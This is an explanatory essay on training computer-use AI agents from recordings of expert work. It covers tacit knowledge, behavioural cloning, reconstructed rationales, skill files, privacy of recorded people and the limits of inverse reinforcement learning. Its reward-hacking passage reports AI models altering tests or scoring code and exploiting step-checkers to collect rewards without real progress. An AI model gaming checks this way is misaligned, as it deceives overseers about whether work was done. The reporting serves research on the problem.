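# Training AI on recordings of expert work, and the risks

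## Work recordings, tacit knowledge and the ways a model learns from them

Some companies and research groups record how skilled people work at their computers and train AI systems on the recordings. The recordings may include keystrokes, mouse clicks, images of the screen and successive versions of a document. Developers usually want to build a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard as an employee would. Meta has set out to capture the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of its US staff for this purpose, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Developers hope that recordings of experts at work contain some of their expertise.

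In an invented but ordinary case, an accountant has to approve or reject an odd invoice. A supplier her firm has used for years has billed €4,180 for "site preparation", which it has never charged for before. The recording software logs her opening the invoice, then the supplier's record, then the purchase order, then two older invoices. She changes the cost code and changes it back. The log then shows no activity for four minutes, until she clicks "reject".

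During those four minutes she rang the site manager, who told her that nobody had prepared any site. No software on her computer captured the call, and the log doesn't contain her reason for making it. She had seen many vague new charges from familiar suppliers over the years and had learned which ones to question. A model given only the log could fit it with several quite different rules, such as rejecting unfamiliar descriptions, this supplier, or whatever comes after a long pause.

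A log like this is a work trace, a time-ordered record of how someone did a piece of work. It differs from the finished product, here a single field reading "rejected", and from a written explanation, such as a note telling the supplier that the charge does not match the order. The note contains only what the accountant thought worth writing down. The trace includes steps she might never mention, such as looking at the two older invoices, but not what she thought of them. Before training, engineers usually turn a trace into a trajectory, a sequence of states (what was on the screen) and actions (what she did next).

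### Tacit knowledge and judgment

Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person knows how to do but cannot fully put into words, and Polanyi's later wording, "we can know more than we can tell", became its slogan. A cyclist, for example, may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person attends to a whole, such as a face or a diagnosis, and relies on many particulars to do so. Because she relies on the particulars without attending to them, she cannot list them. If she turns her attention to them, her performance suffers, as when a batsman looks at his bat and loses the stroke.

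Polanyi also considered motion studies, the closest thing in his time to a work trace. They break a skilled movement into its elements, and he granted that they can identify acts the performer could not have named. But he thought they were always incomplete, because learning a skill also requires discovering the knack of coordinating those elements. Both points apply to office work. The log includes the two older invoices, which an interviewer might never hear about, but it does not show what the accountant was looking for in them or how much weight she gave to what she found.

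Polanyi's argument leaves open the possibility that a program could learn tacit knowledge from recordings. He says a pupil closes the gap between instruction and skill by an intelligent effort, and so discovers something the teacher could not put into words. A learning program might do the same, given enough examples. The form of the recording also matters. Polanyi mentions that the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of the man walking about.

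Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that knowing facts, however many, does not amount to having a skill. A clever chess player could teach a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he knows. The opponent could memorise them all and still play badly, because it takes intelligence to see which maxim fits the position. If applying a maxim well required first consulting another, that one would require a third, and no intelligent act could begin. Ryle concluded that skill lies in how a person does something and need not involve any extra steps. Two accountants who reject the same invoice could therefore leave identical logs, even if one thought about it and the other had been rejecting every unfamiliar charge all week.

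Yet Ryle also held that people show their intelligence in what they do, and that experts can demonstrate what they know even when they cannot explain it. On that view, a recording of the work is a better place to look for skill than a manual. But a skill is a disposition that a person exercises across many situations, so one performance is weak evidence of it. Ryle contrasted training with the drill that produces a circus seal's tricks. To tell a trained skill from a drilled habit, an observer needs varied cases, including some in which the habit would give the wrong answer.

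Philosophers still dispute the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Intellectualists hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a swimmer knows that a certain way of swimming is a way to swim, and grasps this fact in a practical form. One counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* involves a recording. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she is able to swim. She now knows a true fact about her swimming, but she would still drown in a pool. The case is a stronger objection to using recordings as instructions than to using them as training material, because training changes what a model does rather than only giving it information.

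The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, thinks the term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things, and the differences between them affect what a recorder can capture.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but someone keeps it secret or does not realise what the other person needs to know. Perhaps the accountant knows that the supplier has a new billing clerk who mixes up customers, and nobody has ever asked her. A recording can capture this kind of knowledge, sometimes better than an interview, because it does not depend on her guess about what is worth mentioning. But the recording has to cover the channel through which the knowledge passes, which in this example was the telephone.

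Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collins holds that people could in principle make it explicit, and a recording with fine enough sensors could capture the movements. Michie and Camacho (1994) gave practical evidence for this in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*. They reported that, given enough samples of a trained expert's behaviour, learning programs could construct rules that behaved much as the expert did, even where the expert could not communicate the skill. A log of keystrokes and clicks captures little somatic knowledge, but accounting does not require much of it.

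Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to capture in a recording. It belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how far the finished product may fall short and still be acceptable. The accountant's sense of how much irregularity her firm and its auditors will tolerate is similar. A recording can capture only how she applied that standard on particular occasions, and the standard shifts when the auditors change or a fraud comes to light.

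Collins says that nobody can make this third kind explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he doesn't mean this as a prophecy. He was writing before large language models, which learn from much of a profession's written discussion before they process any work traces. How much collective knowledge they gain this way is an open question, and experiments will do more to answer it than definitions. An expert's actions also can't be sorted neatly by kind because, as Collins stresses, all three kinds usually occur together.

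Judgment here means choosing well where no written rule settles the choice. The firm may have a rule that charges outside the purchase order go back to the supplier, but the order in this case covers drainage work, and the rule does not settle whether site preparation is part of drainage. Judgment overlaps with tacit knowledge but is not the same. Balancing on a bicycle takes tacit knowledge but little judgment, and a court may exercise a good deal of judgment and still explain its reasons at length. Only cases that the rules leave open test judgment, and the log of an ordinary week may contain few of them.

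### Imitation, reward and written instructions

The most direct use of a trace is imitation. Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded state. Given the accountant's screen just before the end of the trace, the model should assign a high probability to clicking "reject".

The method is older than language models. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, modified a flight simulator to log what a human pilot did, and used the log to build an autopilot. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, producing about 90,000 events. Each event paired a control setting with the airspeed, altitude, heading and other readings. A learning program then turned each pilot's log into if-then rules, with a separate set for each control. One take-off rule was roughly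 to pull back on the stick once the plane was moving, until the nose was more than four degrees up. An autopilot using these rules flew very smoothly, because the program had pruned away many of the pilots' slips and corrections.

The flight logs, like the invoice log, did not record what prompted each action. A pilot takes at least a second to respond to a sudden event, and often prepares a response before the event occurs. To learn from the log, the program needs each action paired with the situation that prompted it, but Bain and Sammut conceded that there was "no way of knowing" which situation that was. They matched each action to the state of the simulator a set interval earlier. Their clones also had no representation of a goal, and could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of the training data.

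When a model is trained by reward instead, it attempts the task many times, and training favours whatever scored well. The recordings can supply the tasks, the right answers or the standard for a good step. Outcome supervision rewards only the final result, such as whether the model rejected the invoice, as the accountant did. Process supervision rewards or corrects each step, such as checking the order or asking someone at the site.

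Researchers worked out this distinction using mathematics problems, where a model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people find the first major mistake in a model's solution, meaning a step that is incorrect or that the solver must undo to reach the right answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step positive, negative or neutral. They used 800,000 of these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step of another model's solution is correct. The product of those probabilities is the score for the whole solution. Five steps at 0.9 each give a score of about 0.59, and if one step drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.07.

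A work trace, such as the recording of the accountant, shows the steps of a task but doesn't label them as correct or incorrect. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) formally distinguishes outcome supervision from process supervision. Under outcome supervision, the learner observes every intermediate state and the final result, but not whether each step was correct. Process supervision adds a correctness label for every step, which requires an expert to evaluate every step or a formal verifier to check every inference. Behavioural cloning avoids the need for labels by treating everything the expert did as correct, including mistakes.

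Because expert labels are expensive, many developers generate labels automatically or use automatic checks to extend a small human-made set. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe both approaches and warn that automatic labelling can propagate errors. A program can check mathematical answers and run tests on code, but it can't check whether an accountant rang the right person.

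Any reward also creates a risk of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. A call centre that pays a bonus for short calls will find some staff hanging up on callers with complicated problems. METR, which tests how well AI models carry out software and research tasks on their own, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had modified the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model in its experiments exploited loopholes, in coding and other tasks. Rewarding the steps does not remove the problem. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes computer-use agents that exploit the step-checker's biases to collect rewards without meaningful progress. For example, an agent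 that earns a point for opening the purchase order can open it without using what it contains.

A developer can also give the model written instructions at the time of use, without changing its parameters. A person or another model studies the traces and writes down how the expert seems to decide, for instance "when a familiar supplier bills for something new, ring the site before approving". A skill file is a set of such instructions for an agent, drawn from recordings or documents of someone's work.

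Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, had GPT-4o write out the decision steps expert maths tutors use when a pupil makes a mistake. GPT-4o worked from conversations containing such mistakes, along with replies from novice and expert tutors. The steps it wrote then guided GPT-4o, and separately human novices, in replying to pupils' mistakes. In both uses, they worked better than the steps that expert tutors had put into words themselves.

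Ryle thought rules were for helping novices, so he would not have been surprised that written rules helped them. The result does not establish that GPT-4o found the experts' actual reasons, because advice can work without matching the thinking of the person it came from. Tutoring by text is also a favourable case because the record contains the tutor's whole reply, whereas the accountant's decisive step was a phone call that the record missed.

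Research on work recordings needs to examine both what a model learns from them and the burdens and risks of collecting and using them. A model might learn an accountant's judgment about odd invoices, or just a habit of clicking "reject" when the screen looks a certain way. Collecting and using the recordings can take up experts' time, lead to mistakes by badly trained systems, and reduce the privacy and bargaining power of the people recorded. Recordings that teach a model more can also increase these harms. For example, a recording of the accountant's phone call with the site manager would give the model access to the accountant's reason for a decision, but it would also capture the site manager, who may never have agreed to be recorded.

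## How recordings of computer work are turned into training data

Before a model can learn from a recording of someone's work, engineers reduce the recording to a short list of actions, match each action to what was on the screen and, in most recent projects, add a written reason for each step. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process. It presents a public collection of recording software, recordings and computer-use agents, built at the University of Hong Kong with the Chinese company Moonshot AI and several other universities. Following the accountant's odd invoice through this process shows where her judgment could be lost from the data.

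### From raw events to a trajectory

The recording program runs in the background on a person's own computer. It captures video of the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. Software provides this tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen, for screen readers and similar aids. For the accountant's last click, the mouse signals would give the position, and the accessibility tree would show that a button labelled "reject" was there. Afterwards she would write down the goal of the task, review the recording and decide whether to upload it.

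A task like the accountant's can produce thousands of raw events, most of them tiny mouse movements. OpenCUA's software merges them by fixed rules. It joins consecutive key presses into one piece of typed text, adds up turns of the scroll wheel, treats Ctrl and C pressed together as one shortcut, and keeps only the start and end of a mouse movement. Her recording would shrink to about a dozen actions, from opening the invoice to clicking "reject". The software then adds a final action that marks the task as finished.

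Merging removes some evidence of her thinking. If her pointer lingered over the words "site preparation" while she read them, the merged record no longer shows it. The length of the four-minute pause for her phone call is lost too. The format includes a "wait" action for pauses of a few seconds but records no durations, so a phone call looks much like a slow-loading page. Losing the duration keeps a model from wrongly learning to reject whatever comes after a long pause, but it also removes the log's only sign that something happened away from the computer.

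Next, the software pairs each action with a state, which is a video frame from just before the action. A frame from the instant of a click would show the pointer already on the button, making the click trivial to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore go back to when the mouse began to move and search backwards from there for the last visually distinct frame. This method doesn't identify what prompted the action, a problem Bain and Sammut also had with their flight logs.

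The frame for the click on "reject" would show the invoice with its original cost code restored. That screen looked the same before and after the phone call. If the site manager had confirmed the work, the same screen would have come just before a click on "approve".

The finished trajectory has the form (I, ⟨s₀, a₀⟩, ⟨s₁, a₁⟩, …, ⟨s_T, a_T⟩), where I is the written goal, each s is a screenshot and each a is an action. Training on these trajectories, called behavioural cloning, raises P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ), the probability the model assigns to the person's next action given the goal and the screenshots and actions so far. In practice, the model usually sees only the last three screenshots, with a short text description of each earlier action.

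### Reasons written afterwards

Plain behavioural cloning worked badly. A model trained on 27,000 trajectories completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 Linux desktop tasks in which a program checks the result. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model also needed to learn reasoning, which the recordings didn't contain. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write a reason for each action. These are reconstructed rationales, which a model writes afterwards, rather than reasons the person gave.

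Claude does this in several passes. It compares the screenshots before and after each action to look for mistakes and redundant steps. It then writes the rationale for the action from the goal, the earlier actions, the screenshots and the action itself. A red mark on the screenshot shows where the person clicked. In the fullest version of the rationale, Claude describes the screen, reviews progress, plans the next move and then states the action. Claude also rewrites vaguely worded goals and scores each trajectory for efficiency and difficulty.

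For the accountant's last step, Claude might write, "The order covers only drainage, and neither older invoice includes site preparation, so I should reject this charge." Every fact in that sentence is on the screen, and the conclusion matches what she did, but she rejected the charge because of what the site manager had told her on the phone. A model trained on this rationale would learn to reject charges that fall outside the order, including legitimate ones that a phone call would have confirmed.

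Any reconstructed rationale has this problem, because its writer already knows the action and has to find a reason that leads to it. Usually several reasons would. OpenCUA checks whether the rationale agrees with the screenshot and the action, but a wrong reason can agree with both. Only the accountant could supply the real reason, either in an interview or by saying her thoughts aloud as she worked (a think-aloud record). Annotators rarely think aloud, partly because of the effort. OpenCUA's annotators completed about ten tasks an hour, averaging 18.6 steps each, so explaining every step would have meant giving a reason about every twenty seconds.

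The search for redundant steps also carries a risk, because OpenCUA excludes those steps from what the model is trained to imitate. That seems right for the cost code that the accountant changed and then changed back. But opening the two older invoices also left the accounts unchanged. A model without information about what she was looking for could easily label those steps redundant, although they helped lead her to doubt the charge.

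Reconstructed rationales nevertheless seem to make agents better at completing tasks. With the whole OpenCUA recipe, the success rate rose from 4.4% to 18.5%. This overstates the effect of the rationales, because the recipe also added general text and image data and extra practice at locating things on the screen. In a narrower comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a model on 17,000 trajectories. It scored 11.5% with short rationales in the style of an earlier project and 15.3% with longer ones that included checks for errors. Both versions had rationales, so the difference measures the effect of improving them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the longer rationales taught the model to notice and correct its mistakes.

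Checking whether the last click worked would help an agent even if the person in the recording wasn't thinking about it. So a higher score on OSWorld is poor evidence that the rationales match anyone's actual reasons, and better evidence that Claude's general knowledge of how to use a computer passed into the new model along with the recordings.

He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, relied on Claude even more heavily, and their comparisons separate Claude's contribution from that of the human recordings. Two people recorded 312 short tasks on Windows computers in a single day. Claude then wrote a rationale for each action as if it had chosen the action itself, following an instruction to "recreate your thought process behind a specific action". The researchers also showed Claude the screen at each step and had it propose nine alternative actions, each with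 a reason. They trained their agent, PC Agent-E, on the human action and the nine alternatives from each step, about 27,000 examples in all.

On a benchmark of 141 Windows tasks, the model scored 14.9% before this training. Training on only the human traces and their rationales raised the score to 17.2%, while adding Claude's suggested alternatives raised it to 36.0%, slightly above Claude's 32.6%. The human traces still mattered, because the model reached only 26.2% when He and colleagues trained it on Claude's own complete attempts at the same tasks. They attribute the gap to errors that build up when Claude works alone. With the human traces, Claude made each suggestion from a screen that lay on the way to a finished task.

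In this experiment, the human recordings were useful mostly for the states that people reached, and much less for the choices they made. Nobody ran the alternative actions to find out whether they worked. Where the accountant opened an older invoice, for example, an alternative might be to click "approve", with a fluent reason attached. He and colleagues also examined tasks that the model could do only after training. Most of the improvement came from better planning, such as recovering from a wrong step, and they saw no significant gain in knowledge of the software. However, the recorded tasks took only about three minutes each in common programs, so they contained little specialist knowledge to pass on.

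### Who made the recordings, and what they agreed to

OpenCUA's recordings come from people performing tasks for the project, and few of those tasks required professional knowledge. The 634 annotators were students, staff of annotation companies and workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. They chose from about 200 popular applications and websites, and could take ideas for tasks from YouTube tutorials. The public dataset contains 22,625 tasks and cost about $32,000, including the model-written rationales. GPT-4o judged that 12.9% of the tasks required professional knowledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not have known the most effective way to do a task. Results from such a dataset are therefore better evidence about learning to operate software than about learning an expert's judgment.

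All the annotators signed a consent form that explained what the program would record and prohibited them from recording private or sensitive information. Recordings stayed on their computers until they uploaded them, and they could review everything first. Members of the research team then reviewed each task, GPT-4o checked it for private material, and the team rejected any task that contained some. GPT-4o sometimes raised false alarms, such as rating a recording as highly sensitive because it showed an empty password field.

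These careful measures suit staged tasks better than real work. The accountant's screen would show bank details, prices and other people's names, so the rule against recording private information would exclude much of her ordinary day. The consent form also covers only the person at the keyboard. A colleague whose message appears on her screen hasn't signed one, and is protected only by the later checks. The data also leaves out people who decline once they understand the risks. Wang and colleagues call this a selection bias and accept it as a consequence of responsible collection.

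### Learning from video without a log

YouTube and similar sites hold far more footage of people using software than a research group could record for itself, but the videos have no log of keys and clicks. An inverse dynamics model produces one by predicting what the person did between each frame and the next. If an invoice is marked "pending" in one frame and "rejected" in the next, the person probably clicked "reject".

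*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a 2022 OpenAI paper by Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, showed that this could work on a large scale. The researchers used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. Contractors played while software logged their keyboard and mouse input, and the researchers trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy on recordings it had not seen. The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained another model on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

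Labelling an action is easier than imitating it because the labelling model can use later frames. It estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), the probability of an action at time t given every frame of the clip. An imitator estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), using only the frames up to that moment, so it has to infer what the player is trying to do. Baker and colleagues found that the labelling model needed about a hundredth as much data as an imitator. But because the labelling model doesn't need to learn intentions, it could label the accountant's click correctly without representing anything about what was wrong with the invoice.

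The Minecraft imitator learned to fell trees and turn the wood into planks, but in an hour of play it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables, a basic workbench, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It was more useful as a starting point for learning by reward. The task was to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. An agent that started from scratch almost never earned a reward. An agent that started from the imitator, after further imitation of early-game videos, made the pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute attempts, compared with 12% for human players.

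Two groups later applied the method to office and other computer software. In *Watch and Learn* (2025), Song, Song and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model on about 600,000 screen changes generated by an automated web browser, then used it to turn online tutorials into 53,125 trajectories. Showing an agent relevant trajectories while it worked raised its OSWorld score by up to 3 percentage points, and training on them raised scores by up to 11 points.

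*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 hours of screen recordings from YouTube. A program that detects mouse cursors kept the 7,377 hours that showed somebody operating software. The labelling model, trained on OpenCUA's logs, extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos. An agent trained only on human demonstrations completed 9.3% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of OSWorld. Training first on the video steps and then on the same demonstrations raised this to 15.8%.

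The agent improved even though many of the labels were wrong. In a test on annotated recordings, the labelling model found about 70% of the actions, but only 8% of single-key presses, which often change little on the screen. People who checked 500 of its labels on new tutorials accepted 66%. Lu and colleagues allowed for such errors by finishing the training on cleaner, human-annotated recordings. These errors may do little harm when an agent is learning where menus are, but they would matter more in accounting software, where a single key press can post a payment.

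Tutorials have an advantage over silent logs because the person often explains what they are doing. GPT-5 wrote the rationales for VideoAgentTrek from the screens and a transcript of the speech within a minute before or after each action. Some of the reasons may therefore come from the person in the video, although a presenter explaining a procedure to an audience is not weighing up a difficult case. Unlike OpenCUA's annotators, the people in the videos did not make their recordings for the project. VideoAgentTrek lists eight standards for choosing a video, such as picture layout, captions and age, and none concerns the uploader's permission.

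### Skill files

Developers can also turn a recording into a skill file without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tools that let users record a task for this purpose.

*Work2Skill* (October 2026) tests the approach on 350 recordings of people successfully completing benchmark tasks, about eight and a half hours in total. An AI agent receives the video, screenshots, input log and any available accessibility data. It chooses what to inspect, drafts the skill file, and returns to the recording when the draft has gaps. Its instructions are to replace details of the particular case with general descriptions, and to keep the rules, the order of steps and the checks for completion.

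With the accountant's recording, such an agent could at least find the four-minute gap, because the log and the video preserve the timing of events, but it still couldn't learn what the site manager said. When the evidence doesn't settle a question, *Work2Skill* requires the skill file to include either a check that the later agent can carry out or a statement of the limitation. A good file might therefore include a note that the reason for the rejection was not visible. The accountant could read that note and add "ring the site", but she couldn't read or edit a model's weights in this way.

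The main test used 64 tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal and office errands such as booking a restaurant, and 286 from OSWorld-Verified. Each agent worked with no skill file, with a Work2Skill file, or with text from one of two earlier systems, ShowUI-Aloha (which describes the recorded actions) and Demo2Tutorial (which turns a recording into a tutorial). The researchers also altered the MyPCBench tasks, such as by changing a flight's destination and date, and reused the original skill files. The table gives average scores out of 100, with partial credit.

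| Agent's model | No skill file | ShowUI-Aloha | Demo2Tutorial | Work2Skill | Altered tasks, no skill file | Altered tasks, Work2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 85.3 | 73.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 | 37.7 | 40.6 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 26.6 | 27.8 | 34.1 | 27.8 | 36.3 |

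Work2Skill raised the four models' scores on the original OSWorld-Verified tasks by 3.1 to 7.5 points. Gains were easier to achieve on these tasks because each agent had instructions drawn from a successful performance of the same task. The altered tasks are a fairer test, and the gains of 3.9 to 8.6 points on them suggest that the files contained reusable procedures. But the altered tasks used the same applications and much the same steps. Neither set of tasks included a case like the accountant's, where two invoices that look alike call for different decisions.

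The quality of a skill file also depends heavily on the model that writes it. GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 points on the original MyPCBench tasks from files it had written itself, but only 1.1 points from files that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B had written from the same recordings. A weaker model may fail to extract a useful procedure from a recording, and a stronger one may add knowledge that the recording doesn't contain, as Claude seems to have done with the OpenCUA rationales.

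The Japanese company NEC has built a system that learns from ordinary browsing instead of staged demonstrations. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that records what a user does on websites. A language model divides the record into episodes, summarises them, and turns the summaries into task lists, wiki pages and step-by-step scripts that both the user and the agent can edit. A simple rule that starts a new episode after a period of inactivity could split the accountant's work at the phone call, separating the rejection from the documents that led to it. In a blind comparison, human judges found the results more accurate when the language model chose the boundaries.

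Recording in cotomi Act stays off until the user turns it on, and the user can pause it at any time. The software masks personal information before it writes to the shared pages. These controls protect the user more than the people the user deals with, whose words may appear in the browser before the masking happens.

Oyamada and colleagues tested whether this accumulated knowledge helps with routine office tasks, such as filtering records and ordering equipment from a catalogue. The success rate rose by up to 10 percentage points from about 51%. For catalogue orders, it rose from about 75% to 99%. However, they used successful runs by AI agents in place of human browsing. Real users get interrupted, make mistakes and visit unrelated pages, and the experiment doesn't show how well the system handles that.

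Professional work often depends on knowledge that screenshots and interaction records cannot fully reveal. Xiao, An and colleagues (2026) therefore included a manual stage in the system they describe in *OmegaUse-SOP*. They worked with a Chinese power engineering company whose staff use a program called PVsyst to simulate solar power plants. The system records an expert, has a model describe each step in words, and then lets people add their own rules and mark the values that should change from case to case. Someone could add the accountant's rule about ringing the site at this last stage.

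Three models completed one, two and three of five PVsyst tasks without these procedures, and all five with them. The weakest of the three completed two when the researchers replaced the written step descriptions with the raw record. These are small numbers, and each result is the best of three attempts. The main comparison also adds the recording and the handwritten rules at the same time, so it can't show how much of the expertise came from the recording.

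### Human recordings in a current system

Larger systems combine recordings with other kinds of training. *Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer-use agent that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. Much of its training consists of repeated attempts at about 40,000 tasks whose results a program can check. The reward depends on the final state of the computer, not on individual steps.

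The training method compares several attempts at the same task. The signal for attempt i is (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + δ), where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If all attempts earn the same reward, as when they all fail, the signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Bai and colleagues therefore keep only tasks that the model completes at least once, but not every time, in eight trial attempts.

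In specialist software, an agent may never reach a correct result by chance if it does not know how the software is used, such as how engineers work in a design program. Bai and colleagues therefore collected recordings of people using design software and Blender, a 3D graphics program. They also recorded people working on desktops with personal files, history and preferences. Their annotators did not explain each step in detail, so a model reconstructed the reasons, and the team removed those that conflicted with the screen or the action. As with OpenCUA, this filter cannot distinguish a person's real reason from another that fits the same screen and action.

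Some of the automatically checked tasks reproduce the accountant's phone call better than a recording of her screen does. In these tasks, a simulated user has information the agent needs and gives it only if the agent asks, so the agent can learn to ask before it acts. But the designers decided in advance what was missing and who knew it, whereas the accountant had to recognise for herself that the documents were not enough.

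Qwen-CUA scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 83.4, GPT-5.5 scored 78.7, and Alibaba's general model Qwen3.7 scored 73.3. OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks from everyday and professional work, was much harder. Qwen-CUA fully completed 18.5% of those tasks, Opus 4.8 completed 20.3%, and Qwen3.7 completed 2.5%. On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, Qwen-CUA scored 64.5, compared with 35.5 for Qwen3.7.

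None of these scores isolates the contribution of the human recordings. Bai and colleagues changed both the demonstrations and the practice tasks between rounds of training, and they warn against reading their progress curves as a controlled comparison. In the final round, learning by reward raised the score on held-out tasks only from 0.734 to 0.770, so the agent already had most of its ability before that stage. But the earlier training mixed human recordings with demonstrations by other models. The large gain on scientific software could have come from recordings of specialists, which might be expected to help most there, or from the scientific and engineering programs that the team added to the agent's practice tasks.

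## Theory: what actions alone reveal, and how imitation goes wrong

When an agent copies an expert badly, its developers can record more experts, and for longer. More recordings reduce some failures of imitation, but others would remain with any amount of data. Theorists can tell the two kinds apart by assuming unlimited data and working out what a learner would still get wrong.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward function assigns each state and action a number for how much a person wants it. Behavioural cloning copies the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the person's actions, in the hope that her aims will still apply where her past actions offer no guide.

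### Many aims fit the same actions

Suppose the accountant rejects every invoice for work that nobody did. She may want accurate accounts or just to avoid questions from the auditors. As long as the auditors query exactly the invoices that are wrong, both aims lead to the same clicks. If careless auditors took over, an accountant who wanted accurate accounts would keep rejecting these invoices, while one who only wanted to avoid questions might stop.

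Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the expert always acts optimally and worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is the best one. The set is large, a problem they called degeneracy, and it always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives, though nothing in the recordings shows that this choice is the right one.

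Later theorists allow the expert to be somewhat inconsistent. In the usual model, she chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/η), where Q is the long-run value of the action to her and η measures how noisy her choices are. Suppose rejecting an invoice is worth 2, approving it is worth 1, and η is 1. She then rejects with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. The probability would be the same if the values were 102 and 101, because it depends only on the difference between them.

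An analyst can therefore add any number Φ(s) to the value of every action in a state without changing the predicted behaviour. In terms of rewards, r(s, a) and r(s, a) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)] produce identical recordings, where s′ is the next state and β is the weight the accountant gives to the future. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone can never determine Φ. The recordings show how strongly the accountant prefers rejecting this invoice to approving it, but not how bad it is to receive such an invoice. An agent would need to know that to decide whether to ask suppliers for documents earlier.

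Often the ambiguity is harmless. An agent that handles the same kinds of invoice in the same firm needs only to choose the right action, and all the reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour rank that action highest. When something changes, they can rank different actions highest, so observing the expert in varied situations helps to narrow them down.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) set aside ambiguities with no practical effect, such as whether every reward is doubled, and studied those that better observation could remove. Their learner chooses the environments in which it observes the expert. The number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem and the precision required. In a simple maze, this method did much better than methods that used a single environment. In *Identifiability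 in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, under the noisy model of choice, observations in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

Observing one expert may be enough to infer her aims if her surroundings change and she adapts, according to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A recording that covers a change of auditors could therefore be more useful than another year under the old ones. However, the proof requires her aims to stay the same, and new auditors might also change how much irregularity she considers acceptable. The paper also notes that real people don't follow its idealised model of choice.

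Beliefs cause a similar problem. One accountant might reject the invoice because she thinks the supplier is careless, and another because she thinks it is dishonest. If a corrected invoice arrived, the first would probably approve it, while the second would investigate further. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) works out the range of actions an agent might take in a new situation, given the different beliefs about the world that fit its past behaviour.

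### Mistakes and preferences

People also make systematic mistakes, and an observer can't distinguish those mistakes from preferences using behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is a "planner" that contains all her rationality and biases and turns R into a policy π (p(R) = π). Even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every state, any reward function fits her behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into π.

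Suppose the accountant approves everything on Friday afternoons. She may be tired and regret it on Monday, or she may care more about leaving early than about the accounts. Recording more Fridays would not settle which explanation is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and by that measure several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the accountant wants nothing and happens to follow π. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she did, including the Friday approvals.

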